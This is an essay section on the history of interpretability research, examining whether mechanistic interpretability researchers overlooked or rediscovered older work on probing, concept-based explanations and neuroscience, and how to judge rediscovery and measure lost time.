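Räuker and colleagues divided their 2022 survey, *Toward Transparent AI*, into 21 subsections. One of the researchers reported in 2023 that only one subsection was about circuits, and that AI safety researchers had done a significant part of the work in just four. This shows that the field was much broader than the part AI safety researchers studied. But the count depends on how finely the survey divides each topic, and AI safety researchers can know about a topic without publishing on it.

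Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024), in *From Insights to Actions*, come closest to measuring who cites whom. They started with every paper from two leading language-processing conferences, ACL and EMNLP, between 2018 and 2023. They then added every work that these papers cited or that cited them, which gave a network of 185,384 papers. A classifier assigned each added paper to a subject area based on its title and abstract. Its accuracy in separating interpretability papers from others was 78% on one test set and 88% on another.

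Most citations to interpretability papers came from outside interpretability. Among papers from the 2023 conferences, a randomly chosen interpretability paper would have more citations than a randomly chosen machine translation paper 57% of the time. In a survey of 138 people in the field, 60% of those who didn't work on interpretability said that it gave them research ideas. Language-processing researchers therefore read and used this work, which makes it hard to argue that the older literature was too obscure to find.

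Even so, Mosbach and colleagues can't tell whether mechanistic researchers were among those readers, because they treat interpretability as a single area and count a citation from a mechanistic paper to a probing paper as one within that area. Their choice of starting papers also favours language processing. The network includes forum posts and articles on company websites only if the citation database records them and a citation links them to the starting papers.

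Their network could still be a starting point for a proper test, but someone would have to label the two research lines separately and choose a baseline. Suppose mechanistic papers make 2,000 references to interpretability work, and 60 of these are to concept-based papers. If concept-based papers make up 10% of the interpretability work available to cite, random citation would produce 200 such references, so the observed number is 0.3 times the expected one. But specialists everywhere favour their own specialty, so a low ratio would prove little without a comparison to other specialties. If papers on saliency maps gave 80 of 2,000 references to concept-based work, their ratio would be 0.4, and the mechanistic papers would look only slightly unusual.

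### How the communities formed

Saphra and Wiegreffe give the fullest account of why language-model research split into two communities. When Olah and his colleagues switched from images to language models in 2021, others in the field were already using similar methods for similar purposes.

Each group then published where the other seldom looked. Until mid-2023, most mechanistic work appeared on blogs and on forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, or circulated in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops. Some people in the community opposed academic publication because they feared it would speed up the development of dangerous systems, while others wanted more contact with academics. Many language-processing researchers didn't know this community was growing.

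This explains why academics didn't cite forum posts better than it explains why mechanistic researchers didn't cite papers on concepts. Academics could easily overlook a forum post, but the papers on concepts appeared at large machine-learning conferences. The paper on TCAV was at ICML, Network Dissection at CVPR, and the papers on debiasing and ACE at NeurIPS. The explanation also doesn't fit Zou and colleagues, who cite four forum posts by Turner's group and many conference papers but omit the research on probing.

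Many of the newcomers had no background in language processing, and some had none in machine learning. They often came because they believed that advanced AI could threaten humanity's survival and that understanding its internals might reduce the danger. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe one training programme, ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), as a key entry point for people from outside machine learning. *Activation Addition* has six authors, of whom three listed MATS as their affiliation and two called themselves independent scholars. Affiliations are only a rough guide to what someone has read, but these authors were less likely to have a supervisor or colleagues who had lived through the debates about probing.

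Introductory guides could then pass the same gap on to their readers. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that popular tutorials on mechanistic interpretability often begin their account of language models in 2021 or 2022. They also point out that a 2022 guide by Neel Nanda, a leading mechanistic researcher, credited activation patching to a paper from that year. Activation patching means copying activations from one run of a model into another, as Marks and Tegmark did. Two other groups had already applied it to neural networks in 2020, so a reader who relied on the guide would cite the 2022 paper and miss the earlier work.

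New vocabulary made the older work harder to search for. A search for "steering vector" won't find a paper that only uses "concept activation vector". Shared terms don't always help either. In 2016, Arora and colleagues described a word's meanings as being in "superposition", but most researchers who searched for that term after 2022 would have been looking for Anthropic's toy models.

Saphra and Wiegreffe are part of the history they describe. They base their account of the tensions largely on posts by language-processing researchers, such as Jacob Andreas's remark that it was the time of year to "reinvent probing again". They focus mainly on the gap between mechanistic research and older research on language, rather than on concept-based explainability. They describe image interpretability before 2020 mainly in terms of saliency maps, and they call the mechanistic approach novel within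 computer vision without mentioning Network Dissection or TCAV. They wrote their history to complain about neglected work, yet they give concept-based explainability very little attention, which suggests that mechanistic researchers weren't the only ones who overlooked it.

### People who worked on both sides

The table lists several people who worked on earlier concept research and later on language models or sparse autoencoders. Anyone who describes the two communities as isolated also has to explain this overlap.

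| Researcher | Earlier work | Later work |
|---|---|---|
| Martin Wattenberg | TCAV (2017) | *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022); inference-time intervention (2023) |
| Fernanda Viégas | TCAV (2017) | Inference-time intervention (2023) |
| David Bau | Network Dissection (2017) | Locating and editing facts in GPT (2022) |
| Tolga Bolukbasi | Debiasing word embeddings (2016) | *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) |
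| Jacob Andreas | Logical formulas for units (2020); MILAN (2022) | Editing a language model's knowledge (2023) |
| Pradeep Ravikumar | Concept-based explanations (2020) | A framework for concept extraction, including sparse autoencoders (2026) |

Two of TCAV's authors therefore helped to develop one of the first popular steering methods. Turner and colleagues write that the inference-time intervention team independently developed a method similar to theirs. That team certainly knew about concept activation vectors, but Turner and colleagues may not have. They also name Andreas and Evan Hernandez, the first author of MILAN, among the pioneers of activation engineering for their 2023 paper on language models. So Turner and colleagues knew of both researchers but cited only the work closest to their own.

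These careers show that some people working on language models knew the older methods, but not how far that knowledge spread. Wattenberg wrote *Toy Models of Superposition* with 15 others, and we can't infer what they had read from his experience with TCAV. Most of the people in the table worked in established laboratories and universities, so newcomers elsewhere may have had little contact with them.

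### Missing citations and missing knowledge

A researcher can know a work and not cite it, perhaps because the review section is short or is organised around a purpose that the older work didn't share, as Turner and colleagues organised theirs around controlling output. A researcher can also cite a work after reading only its abstract, or copy the reference from another paper. Zou and colleagues cite TCAV, so they had heard of it, but we can't tell from the citation whether they knew about the problems with its significance test.

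Researchers can also know about a problem without changing their methods. Been Kim introduced CAVs, which are classifier weights, at about the time she co-wrote a paper on the problem with interpreting such weights. We can't tell from any reference list whether she saw the connection and thought it unimportant, or didn't see it.

Showing that researchers didn't know about a work takes more evidence than its absence from their reference list. The best evidence would be a statement from the researchers, followed by drafts or correspondence. If a later version of the paper adds the reference after a critic points it out, that suggests the team hadn't known about the work, although reviewers sometimes demand citations to work a team already knew. Without such evidence, a missing reference shows only that readers didn't learn about the older work from the paper. For someone new to the field, that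 may matter as much as what the team knew.

### Convergence since 2024

The communities had begun to mix before 2025. The largest workshop on the analysis of language models held a panel on mechanistic interpretability in 2023, and the organisers of a mechanistic interpretability workshop at ICML in 2024 came from both groups. When Saphra and Wiegreffe wrote their history, they discussed it with Olah and Nanda, with Belinkov and Elazar from probing research, and with Thomas Fel, who works on concepts in image models. They argue that many language-processing researchers adopted the label "mechanistic" because it attracted students, funding and attention, so adopting it doesn't necessarily mean that these researchers began reading different papers.

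Studies that use methods from both literatures provide stronger evidence than passing citations, because comparing the methods requires researchers to work through both literatures in detail. In 2025, Fel and colleagues developed more stable sparse autoencoders for image models and compared them with older concept-extraction methods. In 2026, Zaigrajew and colleagues tested steering methods for language models alongside CAVs and found that several were the same calculation.

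Moshkovitz and colleagues collected a larger set of 617 papers on explainability from six machine-learning conferences held between 2023 and 2025, and had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answer 20 yes-or-no questions about them. The model classified 31% as mainly about concept-based explanations and 19% as mainly about mechanistic interpretability. A paper could be in both groups, and the researchers suspect that many papers on sparse autoencoders were. But their question told the model to count sparse autoencoders as concept-based, so the 31% isn't evidence that the people who wrote those papers saw their work that way.

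The share of mechanistic papers rose at all three conference series, from 8% to 17% at ICML, from 18% to 23% at NeurIPS and from 20% to 30% at ICLR. The share of concept-based papers rose at two and fell at one. The team checked only 25 of the language model's answers and agreed with 88% of them, so the model's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere between about 70% and 96%.

They also ran the same questions on papers from two conferences in 2025.

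| Main topic | CVPR (vision) | ACL (language) |
|---|---|---|
| Concept-based explanations | 42% | 25% |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 8% | 27% |

The two topics were about equally common in the language papers, while the vision papers were still far more likely to be about concepts. But the published percentages only correspond to whole numbers of papers if they are based on 26 papers from CVPR and 56 from ACL, fewer than the 79 and 108 that the team collected. At CVPR, the difference would then be 11 papers to 2. The figures also count papers by topic, not by citation, so they can't show whether the 15 mechanistic papers at ACL drew on any of the work on concepts in images.

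## Judging whether a method is a rediscovery

Reference lists show which papers a team acknowledged, but to decide whether the team repeated an older method, someone has to compare the methods themselves. Four questions help:

1. Is the computed object the same? Given the same activations, would both methods return the same direction, score or label?
2. Are the assumptions the same? What has to be true of the network and the examples for each method to work?
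3. Do researchers validate it in the same way?
4. Does it allow something that was impossible before?

A contrastive steering vector is the same object as a CAV computed as a difference of means, but not the same as one taken from a classifier's weights.

Two methods can use the same calculation but rest on different assumptions. Debiasing a table of word embeddings and ablating a direction in a running model both subtract one component, but ablation also depends on later layers not rebuilding it. The methods may also be validated differently, and the newer method may have the weaker check. GPT-4's labels, for example, were checked less rigorously than Network Dissection's.

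The answer to the last question depends on which earlier method is used for comparison, and the fair choice is the closest one. Steering can change what a model writes, which TCAV never attempted, but by 2017 researchers could already make a generated face smile by adding a vector.

If the object and the assumptions are the same and nothing new becomes possible, the method is an old one with a new name. If the same calculation makes something new possible, it is better described as a new application. If the object differs, the method is new, although people who use it may still repeat an old mistake. These judgments don't depend on whether the later team knew the older method, which determines only whether the team borrowed it or rediscovered it.

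### Renamed and repeated at a cost

Stephen Casper, a PhD student at MIT who works on interpretability, argued in 2023 that AI safety researchers had renamed and repeated several lines of work from mainstream machine learning. One of his examples was contrast-consistent search, a 2022 method that trains a probe on unlabeled pairs of statements, one true and one false. Casper thought "contrastive probing" would describe it better. He also complained that the paper introducing the method ignored the probing literature, which already included probes trained without labels. He called his objections to the name nitpicks, but thought such names kept researchers apart.

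In a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Casper said that separate vocabularies were a little confusing at best and at worst left people working on the same thing in isolation. He included himself in this criticism, and said that nobody can read all of machine learning, so people who focus on AI safety mostly see what others in AI safety discuss.

Saphra and Wiegreffe collected similar complaints from language-processing researchers. Some were milder than they sound. Yoav Artzi called one result "not new" but added that current language models probably do the same thing much better than older methods did. Tim Davidson found it both exciting and concerning to watch mechanistic researchers "rediscover" that representations can form shapes such as rings, and he recommended a paper that would let them skip some steps. Saphra and Wiegreffe think the newer community is also repeating old debates,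 such as how flexible a probe should be and whether correlations are enough.

There is little evidence that missing outside work held AI safety researchers back. When Filan asked which outside work deserved to be better known among them, Casper said he didn't have a very good answer, though he mentioned research on inputs designed to expose a network's flaws. He had also compiled a list of 21 or 22 papers that used interpretability or similar tools to diagnose or fix models. Most came from outside the AI safety community, but he called the list subjective and incomplete. The list suggests that useful work existed elsewhere, but it doesn't show that anyone wasted time by missing it.

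### A different aim

Others reply that mechanistic interpretability has a different goal. Olah wanted to recover the algorithm a network had learned, while much of explainable AI tries to justify individual predictions. Kästner and Crook (2024) develop this into a philosophical argument in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*. They say most explainability research follows a "divide-and-conquer" strategy, in which researchers choose a method to suit a particular user and situation. The LIME method, for example, shows which parts of an input mattered most to one decision. Kästner and Crook want researchers to study networks as biologists study organisms, by combining many experiments into an account of how the parts work together.

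Their main example is Olah and colleagues' work on curve detectors in InceptionV1. The team sorted the units in the early layers into families, then traced the connections from the curve detectors back to the input. They tested the detectors on photographs and on artificial curves with different colours and fills. They then wrote weights by hand for a new network that followed their explanation, and it responded to images much as the original did. The original circuit has about 50,000 parameters, so reproducing its behaviour by hand is a demanding test of the explanation. Probes and steering vectors don't give researchers a comparable circuit to rebuild.

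*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes the aim in similar terms. It defines the field by its search for causal mechanisms and by its audience, mainly researchers and developers rather than the public. It draws on *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), whose many co-authors include Casper, as well as David Bau and Martin Wattenberg, who worked on the older research on concepts. Williams and colleagues object to its ambition of "carving neural networks at their joints" because they doubt that there is only one correct way to divide a network into parts.

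A different aim doesn't make a method new. Kästner and Crook say the difference lies in how researchers combine methods, not in the methods themselves. They count dictionary learning and representation engineering as mechanistic, although Zou and colleagues presented the latter as an alternative. Williams and colleagues are willing to apply that label to older work in explainable AI that also looked for mechanisms. Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, treats network dissection as one of several tools for breaking a network into functional parts.

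The contrast also fits LIME and saliency maps better than it fits research on concepts. Network Dissection describes units and doesn't explain individual predictions. Kästner and Crook cite it as a rare academic example of research into how networks are organised, but they also cite a critic who doubts that it can establish what the parts do. Even the contrast with saliency maps has weakened. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that mechanistic researchers now use gradient-based attribution, the kind of method Olah wanted to distinguish his approach from.

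The argument is more convincing for research on circuits. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite induction heads, which help a language model continue a pattern such as "ABABA". Some attention heads locate an earlier "A", and others attend to the token that came after it, so the model can predict "B". Earlier researchers had described what single heads did, but the research on induction heads explained how heads worked together. A paper that computes one direction and adds it to a layer explains much less about the computation, so it can't be called new on these grounds.

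### The value of working something out again

One reader disagreed strongly with Casper and argued that reinvention can be productive. People don't see every consequence of what they know, so reframing an old idea can be a shortcut to the consequences they missed. Working out a method also teaches someone how to find such methods, whereas reading about it may give them only the result.

Another reader thought it normal for two groups to study the same idea under different names, and said the slight differences in their perspectives can be useful. He added that a critic with hindsight can find a predecessor for almost any paper.

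Casper accepted that reframing could be productive, but replied that this was no evidence that it had been productive in the cases he had criticised. In his interview with Filan, he gave Turing machines and lambda calculus as an example of productive reframing. These two definitions of computation turned out to be equivalent, and he thought studying both had arguably taught people more than studying one would have.

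Independent work can also serve as a check. For example, Marks and Tegmark reached the difference of means by a different route from Pahde and colleagues, so their agreement is somewhat better evidence than agreement between two papers that copied the same source. But both teams assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction, so their agreement doesn't test that assumption. A researcher can get the benefits of working out a method independently, then look for predecessors before publishing.

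### Entanglement and superposition

Casper's most detailed example concerns "polysemantic" and "superposition". In 2012, Bengio and colleagues used "entanglement" for representations that mix several things across neurons, and a large literature on "disentanglement" followed. In 2016, Arora and colleagues described words with several meanings as "polysemous" and their embeddings as a "superposition" of those meanings. In 2020, Olah and colleagues used "polysemantic" for units and "superposition" for layers. Casper complained that their essay mentioned entanglement without citing research on it, although "entanglement" was then the more common term. In his view, this started a line of research that caused confusion and duplicated work.

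Casper made a similar complaint about softmax linear units, a 2022 design that makes the neurons in a layer compete to be active. This competition, called lateral inhibition, was already a familiar way to reduce entanglement, and AlexNet had used a form of it. Filan objected that the paper mentions lateral inhibition, so the team had hardly reinvented it. Casper agreed that the team probably knew the older work, but worried that others in the community might treat this technique as more special than it was and overlook the alternatives.

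Readers also thought Casper had exaggerated. One said he hadn't produced an older paper on entanglement that made the same points as Anthropic's papers and reported similar experiments. On this view, a general resemblance isn't enough to show that a method is a rediscovery. Casper replied that the missing citations mattered less to him than the needless separation. He also acknowledged that Elhage and colleagues had discussed earlier research much more thoroughly in 2022 than Olah's group had in 2017 and 2020.

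The definitions Casper gave Filan help settle part of this. He said that a representation is entangled when neurons and concepts don't match one to one, and that a layer is in superposition to the extent that its concepts' directions aren't perpendicular. A layer can therefore be entangled without being in superposition. Suppose a layer with two units represents "cat" as (0.71, 0.71) and "car" as (0.71, −0.71). The first unit responds equally to both, so it is polysemantic and the layer is entangled. But the directions are perpendicular, so a picture of a cat scores 1 for "cat" and 0 for "car". Rotating the axes by 45 degrees would give each concept its own unit.

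Adding a third concept, "clock", gives three directions in a plane, which can't all be perpendicular to one another. A rotation doesn't change the angles between them, so no choice of axes can remove the overlap. A layer with more concepts than units must be entangled, but a layer can be entangled without being in superposition.

"Polysemantic" therefore looks like a new name for an old observation, at least when it describes a single unit. Superposition, as Elhage and colleagues define it, is a more specific claim about why the mixing occurs. The table applies the four questions to that claim and its two proposed predecessors.

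| Question | Entanglement | Word meanings in superposition (2016) |
|---|---|---|
| Same object? | No, since rotation can remove entanglement but not superposition | Nearly, since both treat a vector as a sum of a few directions from a large set |
| Same assumptions? | Partly, but most of the research concerns autoencoders | Partly, but a word's vector always contains all its meanings, while most features are absent from any one input |
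| Same validation? | Partly, since both often use artificial data with known answers | No, since people already know what "tie" can mean, while a toy network needs an invented list of features |
| Anything new in 2022? | Yes, an account of when a network benefits from overlapping features | Yes, for the same reason |

Casper doubted that the focus on autoencoders mattered, because an encoder can supply the features for a classifier. This is a reasonable argument against treating the two literatures as separate fields, but it doesn't show that their central ideas are identical.

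Superposition has closer predecessors than entanglement. Casper mentioned a 1989 study of "distributed coding" that had considered how to represent more concepts than there are dimensions, and he told Filan that researchers on superposition had pointed out that it resembles sparse coding. The 2016 work on word meanings is also closer, because Arora and colleagues recovered the meanings with a kind of dictionary learning. The idea was therefore old, but the 2022 paper on toy models, which made "superposition" a common term, added an explanation of when to expect it. Casper's criticism applies more to the 2020 essay than to that paper.

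### What the field took from neuroscience

The same question came up two years later about brain research. People often call mechanistic interpretability "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that it has no shared concepts, methods or standards yet. *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (Sharkey, 2025) argues that the field inherited nearly all of these from computational neuroscience and connectionism, an older tradition that studies the mind with simple neural networks. For example, in 1959 neuroscientists were already looking for the images that most excited single brain cells. They also disabled parts of the brain to find out what those parts did.

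Sharkey thinks the field got into trouble by failing to import the idea of mixed selectivity from neuroscience. Neuroscientists had known for years that a single cell can respond to a mixture of things, but mechanistic interpretability researchers treated polysemantic neurons as a crisis. The remedy they eventually adopted, sparse dictionary learning, was also well known in neuroscience.

A reader with a background in neuroscience found some of the parallels superficial. Every experimental science changes things to see what happens, the reader argued, so ablating neurons doesn't show a special debt to brain research. The reader thought mechanistic interpretability researchers would undoubtedly have come up with ablation even if computational neuroscience had never existed, but found it hard to say much about the other methods. Another reader asked why Sharkey's history left out explainable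 AI. This reader said that mechanistic methods kept failing in the same ways as older explanation methods, and that reading the explainable AI literature would be an easier step than turning to neuroscience.

When asked what difference the argument made in practice, Sharkey said that more familiarity with neuroscience might have saved the community some time, but not a huge amount. He added that mechanistic interpretability had by then largely overtaken computational neuroscience as a source of useful ideas. Sharkey helped introduce sparse autoencoders to the field, so this is an informed guess, but he didn't say how he arrived at it, and it doesn't cover the research on concepts in image models.

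### Why a delay doesn't measure lost time

Overlooking earlier work can delay a field only once the field is working on a problem that the earlier work could help solve. Olshausen and Field published their sparse coding method in 1996, and mechanistic researchers took up sparse autoencoders only in 2022 and 2023, but nobody was trying to interpret a large language model in 1996. By Sharkey's account, Olah began to stress the problem of polysemantic neurons in 2018, and the field made little visible progress on it until 2022. Reading more could therefore have helped for about four or five years, not 27. Even that is an upper limit, because Olah's group spent much of the time on other problems, such as the curve circuit and the move to language models.

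The length of a delay also doesn't measure how much work people repeated. Suppose a 2019 paper identifies an error, and in 2023 three teams each spend two months finding the same error independently. The delay is four years, and the repeated work is six team-months. If the older paper had appeared in late 2022, the delay would have been only a few months, but the teams would have repeated the same amount of work.

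Better evidence would come from the teams' own notebooks, drafts or code, which could show that a team spent months on a problem that already had a published solution. Someone would then have to run the older solution on the newer problem, using the computers and models available at the time, to see whether it would have worked. Comparing teams that knew the older literature with teams that didn't would be less reliable, because well-read researchers also tend to have more experience. A training programme for new researchers could avoid this problem by giving a random half of its participants a reading list of older work and recording how often each group repeated a known mistake.

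Reading the older literature also takes time. If 20 teams each spent two weeks on it to save the six team-months in the example, they would use 40 team-weeks to save about 26. The reading would still be worthwhile if it also prevented other mistakes, or if one team read the papers and wrote a good summary for the rest.
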